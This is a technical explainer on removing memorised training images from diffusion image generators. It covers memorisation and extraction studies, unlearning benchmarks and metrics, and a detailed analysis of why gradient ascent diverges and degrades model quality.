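# Gradient ascent and preference optimisation for removing training images from image generators

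## How image generators memorise training images, and what deleting one means

Gradient ascent and preference optimisation are two ways of fine-tuning an image generator so that it stops reproducing a particular picture from its training data. Gradient ascent adjusts the model to increase its training error on that picture, whereas ordinary training reduces it. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour other pictures over that one more strongly than a frozen copy of the same model does. These methods are needed because a generator trained on millions of images can store a few of them closely enough to reproduce them, and retraining a large model from scratch without the image is too expensive to do for every request. Most research on removing single images concerns diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

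### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model is at bottom a network that cleans up noisy pictures. To make one training example, the training program takes a clean image $x_0$, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and draws two things at random. One is a timestep $t$, a whole number usually between 1 and 1,000 that sets how much noise to add. The other is a list $\epsilon$ of Gaussian random numbers, one for each pixel value. The program then mixes image and noise:

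$$x_t = \gamma_t\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

The model's designers fix the coefficients $\gamma_t$ and $\sigma_t$ in advance. At a small timestep, $\gamma_t$ is close to 1 and $\sigma_t$ is close to 0, so the picture barely changes. By the last timestep, the picture is almost entirely noise.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ because its behaviour depends on adjustable weights $\theta$, receives only $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its denoising loss on an image is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over timesteps and draws of noise:

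$$L(\theta; x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training moves the weights downhill, step by step, on the average of this loss over the whole training set.

A single pixel shows the arithmetic. Suppose its value is 0.8, the coefficients are $\gamma_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, and the random draw is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. If the network predicts noise of 0.3, the squared error is 0.04. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image, because solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives

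$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\gamma_t}$$

which here comes to 0.64 / 0.6, or about 1.07, where the truth is 0.8. The network missed the noise by 0.2 and the pixel by 0.27, and the ratio between the two errors is exactly $\sigma_t/\gamma_t$. A low denoising loss on an image therefore means that the network can recover that image from its noisy versions.

Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the formula above turns that prediction into a guess at a clean image. The sampler (the procedure that drives generation) then mixes the guess with the predicted noise again, at a slightly lower noise level. These steps repeat, commonly for about fifty rounds, and detail appears only in the later ones. The first guesses are blurry because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all the pictures that might be under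 the noise.

An unconditional model takes no instructions, so the user of an unconditional face generator cannot choose which face it draws. A text-to-image model also receives a prompt, which a language encoder turns into numbers. During training the prompt is the image's caption, and the program occasionally omits it so that the network learns to work without one. During generation the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference by using $\epsilon_\varnothing + g(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$ with $g$ greater than 1. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes images follow their prompts more closely.

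Stable Diffusion is also a latent diffusion model. A separate network first compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent. All the noising and denoising is done on the latent, and a decoder then turns the finished latent back into pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, while its latent has 16,384. The formulas stay the same, with the latent in place of the image.

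### When a model copies

A network that fully minimised the training loss would copy its training images. For a finite training set, this network would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, with each image $a$ weighted in proportion to $\exp(-\lVert x_t - \gamma_t a\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2)$. At high noise, many images share the weight. As the noise fades, the nearest image takes nearly all of it, so every generation would end on a training image. Real networks can't reach this minimum because they have too few parameters to store every image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a count of 160 million training images for Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters, or fewer than six per image.

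For some training images, though, the network can produce a near copy. Nasr and colleagues counted a training image as extracted if an algorithm that never receives the image can make the model generate something almost identical, with a small root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion returned a training photograph of her at a distance of 0.031. The definition is deliberately strict. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a perfectly recognisable picture of him, but it did not count because the closest training images were more than 0.3 away.

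To find copies, researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Pictures generated from different noise should differ, so the researchers flagged a caption whenever at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly the same. Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns* reports 94 direct matches and 109 near-matches, or about 0.03% of the images tried. The most duplicated images are the most at risk of being copied, so the rate of near-exact copying across the whole training set is presumably lower. But the search did not cover partial copies or most of the training set.

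Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found more kinds of copying with less compute. Given a memorised caption, a model produces a sharp picture after one denoising step, while other captions produce a blur. Webster used this difference to sort captions and extracted 71 exact copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion. The search also found 37 copies of training images filed under a different caption, and 45 template copies, in which most of the picture is identical and one region varies. Many of the templates come from online shops that post the same furnished room with every available colour of carpet.

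Duplication is a large part of why generators memorise these images and not others. Webster reports from earlier work that almost a third of LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, consists of near-duplicates. The average loss counts every copy, so an image that occurs 500 times affects the weights 500 times as strongly as an image that occurs once. The developers of the second version of Stable Diffusion removed duplicates before training, and that model yielded only 4 exact copies. It still yielded 21 templates, because an ordinary duplicate filter misses pictures that differ in the carpet.

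But many heavily duplicated images are never reproduced. Webster found that copies of the images that are reproduced are more likely to share a caption. This makes sense given the training loss, because if a caption accompanies only one picture, the network has nothing else to average over for that caption, and its best guess is the picture itself.

In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that a memorised prompt produces the same image whatever the starting noise, and that the gap between the network's predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large throughout generation. They assembled 500 such prompts from Webster's list. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) were still using 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4, along with 219 for v2.0.

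There is also a theoretical account of why a low loss turns into a copy. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, start from the ratio that appeared in the one-pixel example. If $L_T$ is the expected loss on a training image $x^*$ and its caption at the last timestep $T$, then the chance that the network's very first guess misses the image by more than a distance $r$ satisfies

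$$\Pr\left(\lVert \hat{x}_0 - x^*\rVert > r\right) \le \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\gamma_T^2}\cdot\frac{L_T}{r^2}$$

up to a correction that vanishes as $\gamma_T$ approaches zero. The ratio $\sigma_T/\gamma_T$ is large at the last timestep, so the loss has to be very small for the bound to say anything. When it is, the network "sees" the training image in pure noise, and guidance then magnifies whatever distinguishes that image from the average one. Raising the loss on the image, which is what gradient ascent does, attacks the condition directly.

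### Why people want images deleted

Some of the demand comes from data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, the "right to be forgotten", and the California Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right. *BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) cites two cases in which regulators enforced such claims against companies that collect faces. An order under the European regulation required Clearview AI to delete residents' faces from its scraped database, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' pictures. The second order is more awkward for developers because it covered trained models as well as data.

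Other images should never have been in the data. Investigators found child sexual abuse material in LAION, which also contains patients' medical photographs that were released by mistake. Makers of image generators have also faced large lawsuits over copyright. Midjourney once banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid pictures resembling a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. According to Wen and colleagues, the ban did not stop the model from recreating it. A prompt filter leaves the image in the model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch the filter off.

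*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an unlearning loss called SISS, concludes that its method may succeed technically but still fall short legally for copyrighted data, because the unlearning itself uses that data as an input. Gradient ascent on an image also requires the image, so a company that has already destroyed its copy, as the law might require, could not use this method.

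### Data unlearning and concept unlearning

Alberti and colleagues define data unlearning as fine-tuning a model to behave as if it had been trained from scratch without a chosen subset of its training images. If $X$ is the full training set, the subset to remove, $A$, is called the forget set, and the remaining images, $X \setminus A$, are the retain set.

Concept unlearning, unlike deleting a training image, stops a text-to-image model from producing a whole subject or style, such as nudity or a particular painter's style, whichever images taught it. Most unlearning research on diffusion models has studied this problem, and many of the methods do not carry over to deleting individual images. They need an anchor, meaning another prompt, class or distribution that tells the model what to produce instead, and an unconditional face generator has no prompts to use as anchors. Concept unlearning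 also requires less precision. Park and Park (2025) point out in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* that removing one individual while the model goes on generating similar ones is harder than deleting the whole cluster of similar examples.

Unlike concept unlearning, data unlearning has a definite standard, which is a model retrained on the retain set alone. The first aim is to match that model, so the unlearned model should no longer generate the forget images unless the retrained one would too. The second is to keep the quality of the model's other images, and the third is to use a small fraction of the computation that retraining takes. In a small test by Alberti and colleagues, training from scratch took 117,500 steps and unlearning took 300.

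The "unless" in the first aim matters because memorised images tend to have many near-duplicates. If a request covers one file and its near-copies stay in the retain set, a properly retrained model might still produce a visually identical picture. Leghettas and Püschel concede that their own method suppresses content which such a model might still generate. The person who asked for the deletion would probably be glad of this, but it is an error by the formal standard. The standard also rules out over-forgetting, in which a model treats the deleted image as extremely improbable, whereas a retrained model would treat it as merely unfamiliar.

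The simplest method is naive deletion, which continues ordinary training on the retain set only. It trains the model toward the right result but barely changes its predictions near the forget image, so the model forgets that image very slowly.

### The three standard tests

Most of the experiments use a common set of tests, which Alberti and colleagues assembled.

The first uses CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 high-quality images of celebrity faces, and an existing unconditional diffusion model that generates faces at 256 by 256 pixels. Alberti and colleagues picked six faces at random and removed each one separately, with 60 steps of fine-tuning. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used ten faces and 40 steps. Of the three, the CelebA-HQ test is the closest to an ordinary privacy request, where one face must be removed while the model goes on using thousands of others.

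The second test is a toy problem using MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Alberti and colleagues added copies of one T-shirt picture from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing, until they made up 1% of the data. A model trained on the mixture drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its outputs. The task is to reduce that to zero without making the digits worse. The model was small enough to retrain, and this is the only one of their three tests whose results include the proper standard. The test is also easy because nothing else in the data looks like a T-shirt.

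The third test uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 and prompts from Webster's list. Alberti and colleagues use 45 prompts, and Shi and colleagues use 48. Holding the prompt fixed turns the text-to-image model into something like an unconditional generator of pictures for that prompt. Each memorised caption has only one training image, so there is no natural retain set. To make one, the experimenters generate 128 images from the prompt and sort them with a clustering algorithm. Copies of the training image become the forget set, and the other images become the retain set.

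For many prompts, all 128 images are copies. In those cases, Alberti and colleagues edited the prompt by hand, adding or deleting small pieces until the images varied. For the caption "Mothers influence on her young hippo", inserting two apostrophes was enough to reduce the copying. They fine-tuned the model on images from the edited prompt, then tested both the original and edited prompts. They counted a run as a success if none of 16 final samples was a copy and image quality stayed above a set level throughout. They admit that the editing is hard to automate.

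This third test is the most realistic in scale but follows the definition least closely. Its retain images are the model's own output, not training data, and nobody has retrained Stable Diffusion without the memorised images. The clustering is also rough. Leghettas and Püschel found that for 10 of the 48 prompts, the retain image closest to the memorised one was similar enough to count as a copy by a common measure.

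### The scores

Experimenters measure forgetting on the forget image and quality on the model's output in general. Five scores recur.

SSCD measures how alike two images are, using a network built to detect copied pictures. Lower similarity to the forget image counts as stronger forgetting. For Stable Diffusion, the test compares pictures generated from the prompt with the training image. The face model is unconditional and might never generate the face in question, so Alberti and colleagues add noise to the original photograph up to timestep 250 of 1,000, let the model denoise it from there, and compare the result with the original. Before unlearning, the score is about 0.87. Much of the face is still visible at timestep 250, and they argue that a model that does not reproduce the face even then is unlikely to generate it from pure noise. They do not give the score for a retrained model,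 so it is unclear how low the score should be.

Conventions for reading SSCD scores differ as well. Leghettas and Püschel put unrelated images at about 0.1 on the Stable Diffusion test and treat anything above 0.5 as significant copying, a threshold taken from earlier work. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as forgotten once its score drops below 0.7. A score of 0.6 is therefore a copy under the first convention and a successful deletion under the second. SSCD also doesn't measure image quality, so a ruined picture can count as a successful deletion.

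Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the forget image is under the model, so a higher value means more forgetting. In the T-shirt test, the NLL was 1.00 before unlearning and 6.17 for the retrained model. Unlearning should therefore bring it close to 6.17 rather than as high as possible.

The remaining three scores concern quality:

- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) passes a large batch of generated images and a large batch of real ones through an image-recognition network and compares the means and the spreads of the features that come out. Lower is better. It describes the batch as a whole and can miss one bad picture.
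- **Inception Score** uses a classifier and needs no real images. It is high when the classifier is sure what each picture shows and the pictures between them cover many classes. Alberti and colleagues use it for the digits.
- **CLIP-IQA** asks CLIP, a network that matches images with text, whether a single picture fits a description of a good image better than a description of a bad one. Higher is better. It pays no attention to the prompt, so a handsome picture of the wrong thing loses nothing.

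None of these numbers is easy to compare between papers, and FID is the hardest because it depends on how many images the experimenter generates, with which sampler and in how many steps. Alberti and colleagues report an FID of 30.3 for the face model before any unlearning, while Shi and colleagues report 17.99 for the same pretrained model. This gap is big enough to change whether naive deletion appears to improve the model or damage it. After naive deletion, FID falls to 19.6 in the first paper but rises to 22.2 in the second. An FID measured after unlearning therefore means little without the same laboratory's FID from before it.

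## Gradient ascent on the images to be forgotten

Gradient ascent, unlike naive deletion, uses the image to be forgotten. It computes the same gradient as ordinary training on that image, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

### From classifiers to diffusion models

The method began as a baseline in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which proposed removing training examples from image classifiers by adding noise to the weights. The baseline, called "Negative Gradient", continued training on the whole dataset for ten passes but multiplied the gradient by −1 for every example in the forget set. Later papers shortened the name to NegGrad.

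The original method had two safeguards. It kept training the classifier on the retain set throughout, and it capped the loss on the forget set at chance level, the loss of a classifier that guesses at random, so that the loss could not diverge. The version of NegGrad that Alberti et al. and Shi et al. tested on diffusion models has neither safeguard.

Even with both safeguards, the method worked on whole classes but not on individual images. When the task was to forget one celebrity entirely, the classifier got all of that person's photographs wrong, as did a retrained model. When the task was to forget a hundred photographs of one celebrity, the classifier still got every one of them right, whereas a retrained model got 15.3% wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the corresponding error rates were 0.0% and 19.3%. This is probably because the retain set still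 contained hundreds or thousands of similar images with the same label, and training on them kept the answers correct. The classifiers also relearned the deleted data quickly, which Golatkar and colleagues took as a sign that the information was still in the weights.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, tried a more literal reversal. During training, the developer records which examples went into each batch and how much that batch changed the weights. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the recorded changes of every batch that contained it:

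$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b\,\in\,\text{batches with the example}} \Delta_b$$

Gradient ascent computes a new gradient at the finished weights, while this method undoes updates made during training. It still doesn't reproduce a retrained model, because each later update depended on the weights left by the earlier ones. In the experiments, accuracy held up when 1% of the batches or fewer were removed and fell quickly beyond that, but a little further training restored it.

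That limit is a much smaller problem for some deletion requests than for others. With 30,000 faces and batches of 64, a single face appears in about 0.2% of batches. But the T-shirt in the MNIST test makes up 1% of the data, so about 72% of batches of 128 contain at least one copy, and undoing them would undo most of the training. Heavily duplicated images, which are the ones generators tend to memorise, have the same problem. Recording the updates also takes a lot of storage, since each is as large as the model, or about 3.6 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion at four bytes per weight. And the recording has to be made during training. Gradient ascent needs only the finished model and the image, which is probably why it became the standard baseline for models that already exist.

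### One step of ascent

For a diffusion model, the quantity to increase is the denoising loss averaged over the forget set $A$:

$$L_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad a_t = \gamma_t\, a + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick an image $a$ from the forget set. If the request covers one image, it is the same image every time.
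2. Draw a random timestep $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them with the image to get $a_t$.
3. Run the network on $a_t$ and $t$, and compute the squared error of its noise prediction.
4. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to every weight.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_A(\theta)$.

Only the plus sign in the last line differs from ordinary training. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a batch of draws and negates the loss so that a standard optimiser can perform the ascent. For the CelebA-HQ faces, Alberti and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000005. Shi and colleagues used the same settings.

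The procedure uses no retain images. This helps when the original dataset is gone or too large to handle, but it also means that the objective has no term to preserve the model's other capabilities.

### Why the error runs away

Squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum, so gradient ascent can increase it indefinitely. Because the gradient grows with the error, ascent speeds up as it proceeds, whereas descent slows down as it approaches the minimum.

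A toy case makes the pace visible. Suppose that each step could change the prediction directly, without going through the weights, and let $e$ be the predicted noise minus the true noise. The gradient of $e^2$ with respect to the prediction is $2e$, so a step of ascent turns $e$ into

$$e + \eta \cdot 2e = (1 + 2\eta)\,e$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, each step makes the error 10% larger. After sixty steps, the error has grown by a factor of $1.1^{60} \approx 300$ and the loss by a factor of about 90,000. Sixty steps of descent with the same step size would have shrunk the error to about 0.2% of its original size.

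The pixel from the earlier example, with a true value of 0.8, a noisy value of 0.88 and an initial error of −0.2, fares like this:

| Steps of ascent | Error in the predicted noise | Squared error | Pixel value the prediction implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −0.52 | 0.27 | 1.49 |
| 30 | −3.49 | 12.2 | 5.45 |
| 60 | −60.9 | 3,708 | 82.0 |

A pixel value of 82 is meaningless if the brightest possible value is 1. Well before values got that high, the sampler would be giving the network inputs unlike anything in its training data.

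Real runs do not accelerate this sharply. Alberti and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Shi and colleagues used a close variant. With Adam, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step however large the gradient becomes, so sixty steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 shift it by about 0.0003. This removes most of the compounding, but the ascent still has no built-in stopping point. Alberti and colleagues describe the same instability in diffusion models, where the predicted noise grows in magnitude and the model eventually forgets the retain set too.

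Classifiers are somewhat better protected. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, also has no upper limit, but the length of its gradient with respect to the classifier's raw scores is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the same toy calculation gives steady growth instead of compounding growth.

This difference would carry over to image generators that have no denoising loss, though the argument here rests more on their training objectives than on experiments with single images. An autoregressive image model generates a picture piece by piece and is trained with cross-entropy on the next piece, so ascent would make each correct piece less likely. Ascent is also the simplest unlearning method for language models, as Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) note in *Loss is Not Behavior*. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and ascent would raise the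 sum of its reconstruction error and a penalty on the code. If the reconstruction error is a squared error, the compounding returns. Ascent is harder to apply to a generative adversarial network (GAN) because its generator has no loss on any particular training image. The image affects the generator only through a second network, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, so a developer would have to reverse that network's training on the image and then let the generator adapt. Alberti and colleagues mention early work by Kong and Alfeld on data deletion in GANs, but the collapse figures below all come from diffusion models.

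### How the damage reaches other images

A runaway error on one face would do little harm if the model kept that face in weights of its own. But the same weights process every image. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix that records how the prediction on an input $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. A step of plain ascent on the forget input $a$ moves the weights by $2\eta\, J(a)^\top e$, and so the prediction on any other input $x$ changes by approximately

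$$2\eta\; J(x)\,J(a)^\top e$$

The product $J(x)J(a)^\top$ measures how much the two predictions depend on the same weights. The toy case above set it to 1 for the forget image with itself. Suppose it is only 0.01 for a retain image. After sixty steps, the prediction on the forget image has moved by about 60.7 and the prediction on the retain image by about 0.6. A shift of 0.6 is a serious error because the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, and it is three times the network's original error on the forget image.

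The overlap between two faces is likely to be much larger than 1%. It must be much larger at the last timesteps, where every generation begins, because the noisy versions of any two images are almost the same input there, and a network that makes errors on one will make errors on the other.

Zhao and colleagues worked out this spread exactly for linear regression. They studied a combined objective, the loss on the retain set minus $\rho$ times the loss on the forget set, and compared its solution with the retrained model. For a single forget example among $n$ training examples, the two models' predictions on an input $x$ differ by

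$$\frac{\rho\, k_x / n}{1 - \rho\, k / n}\; r$$

where $r$ is the retrained model's error on the forget example. The number $k$, which they call self-leverage, is large when the forget example is unlike the retain data. The number $k_x$ measures how strongly a change aimed at the forget example carries over to $x$, and for retain inputs they call it cross-leverage.

The denominator doubles the gap when $\rho k/n$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. At 1, the combined objective no longer has a minimum, and training diverges even though the loss still includes the retain set. An unusual image reaches this limit at a smaller $\rho$ than an ordinary one, which is a problem because someone asking for a deletion can't choose how unusual the image is.

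Ascent works worse without a retain loss, because the objective then has no penalty for changes that ruin thousands of retain images. In the formulas above, $k$ and $k_x$ reduce the influence of directions in which the retain data tightly constrain the weights. Zhao and colleagues find that this reduction disappears for pure ascent, leaving only the raw similarity of the inputs.

### What happened in the experiments

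In every test, gradient ascent made the forget image less likely, and in every test it damaged the generator badly.

| Test | Experimenters | Steps | Quality, before and after | Forgetting, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Alberti and colleagues | 60 | FID 30.3 → 334.3 | SSCD 0.87 → 0.02 |
| CelebA-HQ | Shi and colleagues | 40 | FID 17.99 → 424.62 | SSCD 0.88 → 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shi and colleagues | 60 | FID 5.27 → 81.02 | SSCD 0.54 → 0.23 |
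| MNIST T-shirt | Alberti and colleagues | 100 | Inception Score 9.6 → 1.3 | NLL 1.00 → 15.79 |
| MNIST T-shirt | Shi and colleagues | 50 | Inception Score 9.67 → 6.60 | NLL 0.81 → 14.84 |

With an FID of 334.3, the model no longer generates recognisable faces, so its SSCD of 0.02 is not the best result, even though it is the lowest in the table.

In the T-shirt test, a hundred steps of ascent raised the NLL to 15.79, far beyond the retrained model's 6.17. The Inception Score was 1.3, against 9.6 for the retrained model. With ten kinds of digit, the score can range only from 1 to 10, so 1.3 means that the digits had lost almost all their variety or almost all their legibility. Shi and colleagues ran half as many steps at half the learning rate and kept a higher Inception Score of 6.60. Their model drew no T-shirts in 50,000 samples, but its FID rose from 1.17 to 276.65, so its digits were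 also poor.

The two CelebA-HQ results are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences from the earlier numbers to the number of fine-tuning steps, but that doesn't explain why forty steps gave a higher FID than sixty at the same learning rate and batch size. Both values are so far above the starting FID that the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

Ascent did the least damage on CIFAR-10, but its FID of 81.02 was still about nine times the 8.77 that naive deletion reached in the same number of steps. Shi and colleagues deleted ten images separately, and the FID after ascent had a standard deviation of 33 across them, so deleting some images evidently damaged the model much more than deleting others. In their Stable Diffusion test, with thirty steps for each prompt, ascent produced the lowest similarity to the memorised images of any method they tried, but it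 again seriously damaged image quality.

### When a single step is enough

There is a setting in which gradient ascent provably works. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse one step of ascent on a classifier that sorts examples into two classes. Their starting point is an earlier result about where training ends up. With logistic or exponential loss, gradient descent on these networks drives the weights toward a solution that separates the classes with a wide margin. For a linear classifier, such a solution is a weighted sum of the training examples:

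$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i \geq 0$ is the weight of its contribution. The gradient of the loss on example $l$ is parallel to $y_l x_l$, so one step of the right size subtracts $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and leaves the other examples' contributions unchanged. If $x_l$ is nearly perpendicular to the other examples, their classification barely changes, and the result is close to what retraining would give.

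Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This case is harder because a small change in the weights can switch a unit on or off for some example, but they show that a tiny correction would restore the original pattern. They also prove a version for several forget examples at once, and show that the network remains accurate on new data in a synthetic case with two clusters.

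None of this covers sixty steps on a diffusion model, which has a different kind of loss and many more layers. The paper leaves the case of deeper networks open. The step size also has to match the example. In the paper's experiment, with ten data points in 1,000 dimensions, steps well above or below the right size gave worse results. Once a correct step has removed an example's contribution, another step in the same direction starts to make that contribution negative, and the model moves past the retrained solution.

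The assumption about perpendicular data is the most demanding. For $m$ examples and $n$ hidden units, the overlap between any two examples of roughly unit length must stay below $0.01/(4mn)$. For the 30,000 faces of CelebA-HQ, this limit would be less than one ten-millionth, even with a single hidden unit. Two images of random noise at that resolution typically overlap by about 0.002, more than 20,000 times the limit, and photographs of faces overlap far more than noise does.

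### When the forget and retain images are related

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, consider the opposite case, where the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent. They argue that ascent then fails for reasons that better tuning can't fix.

Their first argument concerns forget sets chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen those examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other unseen data, which is very well if it is a good classifier. For 1,000 random examples, the chance that its accuracy on the forget set differs from its true accuracy by more than five percentage points is at most 1.4%. A method that pushes forget-set accuracy far below that level moves the model away from the retrained one. The bound isn't useful for a single image, but the reasoning still applies, since a retrained face generator would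 denoise the missing photograph about as well as any other unfamiliar face.

The second argument is about correlated data. In an extreme case, a classifier is trained on 100 identical examples, ten of which are to be deleted. It has a single weight $w$, an exponential loss $e^{-w}$ and a small penalty $0.05\,w^2$. The best weight is about 1.75, and retraining on the remaining ninety examples gives the same weight because the average loss has not changed. If descent on the retain set is combined with equally weighted ascent on the forget set, the two average losses cancel, and the remaining penalty drives the weight to zero. The original model already matched the retrained one, so every step makes it worse. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the combined method also moves away from the retrained model from the start in a range of less extreme cases. An image with near-copies in the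 retain set is close to this situation.

Training on the retain set afterwards may not undo the harm done by gradient ascent. In a small example with squared error, two of four identical points are deleted. Ascent on the deleted pair cancels descent on the remaining pair, and the decision boundary moves to a position that misclassifies both remaining points. That position is a local minimum, so ordinary fine-tuning does not move the model out of it.

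Their experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers compare the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, across many learning rates and run lengths. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. For the most influential training images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For one forget set, however, some runs that alternated ascent and descent came closer to retraining without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

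The two theories are compatible because they apply to different cases. The result of Melamed and colleagues requires almost no overlap between forget and retain data, while the counterexamples of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues have a lot. Between these extremes, the cross-leverage of Zhao and colleagues indicates how much damage to expect, at least in the linear case. An image generator seems much closer to the high-overlap end. Even the T-shirt, which looks nothing like a digit, shares a network and a set of nearly pure noise inputs with the digits, and removing it by ascent wrecked the digits.

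### Early stopping, smaller steps and clipping

Stopping ascent early may keep it from going too far, but the right stopping point is hard to identify. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried to forget only ten random images, some runs of pure ascent came close to the retrained models without breaking the classifier. The researchers could identify those runs only by comparing them with the retrained models, and a developer who had a retrained model would not need ascent. Models also unlearn individual examples at different speeds, so a stopping point that suits one image may not suit another.

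A developer could stop when the loss on the forget image reaches the typical loss on similar photographs that the model has never seen. This target is reasonable and much better than a fixed number of steps, but it is not sufficient, because the model may reach that loss and still not behave as if it had never seen the image. Zhao and colleagues tuned several unlearning methods on a digit classifier until each matched the retrained model's forget-set loss, and the resulting classifiers still behaved differently from the retrained model and from each other. The diffusion results in the table come from the end of fixed-length runs, so they do not rule out a useful stopping point earlier in the run.

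The cap that Golatkar and colleagues used is a cruder form of early stopping. A denoiser also has a chance level, an average squared error of 1 per pixel value, which a network gets by always predicting zero noise. Capping the loss there would prevent the worst of the divergence. But a good face model does far better than chance on most noisy versions of a face it has never seen, so the cap would still allow a lot of over-forgetting. Preference optimisation, covered in later sections, instead makes the push to raise the loss fade gradually.

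Smaller steps slow the growth of the loss but don't prevent it. In the toy case, reducing $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 means that sixty steps multiply the loss by 3.3 instead of 90,000, but about 575 steps still produce the 90,000-fold increase. This makes it easier to stop at a chosen loss, but doesn't help in choosing that loss. Smaller steps help more when another objective counteracts the ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that pairs ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set and uses the smaller step size for the ascent to limit instability.

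Gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient, has a similar effect. If the limit in the toy case is the gradient's initial length, the error grows by the same amount at each step and reaches 7 times its original size after sixty steps, instead of 300 times. The loss is then 49 times its original value and still rising. Clipping helps even less with Adam, which already rescales the gradient.

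Alberti and colleagues use a stronger kind of clipping in SISS, their combined loss. They hold the ascent gradient to about 10% of the length of the gradient from the retain set, and prove that a small enough step then reduces the retain loss, as long as the retain gradient is not zero. The proof would hold for any added vector of that length, so it does not guarantee forgetting, which they establish by experiment. This clipping also requires a retain gradient, which pure ascent does not have.

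## Balancing ascent against a loss on the images to keep

Gradient ascent alone does not protect the other images. Adding the ordinary loss on the retain set helps protect them, but the two terms often conflict, so their relative weights must be chosen. Naive deletion is the limiting case in which ascent has zero weight.

### Why naive deletion is slow

Naive deletion minimises $L_{X\setminus A}(\theta)$, the average denoising loss on the retain set. Shi and colleagues call this objective unbiased, because training from scratch on it would produce the retrained model.

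But fine-tuning usually runs for far too few steps to reach that point. In the CelebA-HQ test, Alberti and colleagues fine-tuned for 60 steps with 64 faces in each batch, or 3,840 faces in all. If they had continued ordinary training on all 30,000 faces instead, the chance of drawing the forget face at least once would have been about 12%. So naive deletion is usually no different from ordinary training that happened to miss one face.

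A longer run would still train the network mostly in the wrong place. As Shi and colleagues point out, the noisy inputs all lie around retain images, while the predictions that need to change are the ones around the forget image. To see how little these regions overlap, take a noisy version $m$ of a retain image $x$. Let $q(m \mid x)$ be the probability density of getting $m$ by adding noise to $x$, and $q(m \mid a)$ the density of getting it from the forget image $a$. On average, the logarithm of their ratio is

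$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(m\mid x)}{q(m\mid a)}\right] = \frac{\gamma_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert x - a\rVert^2$$

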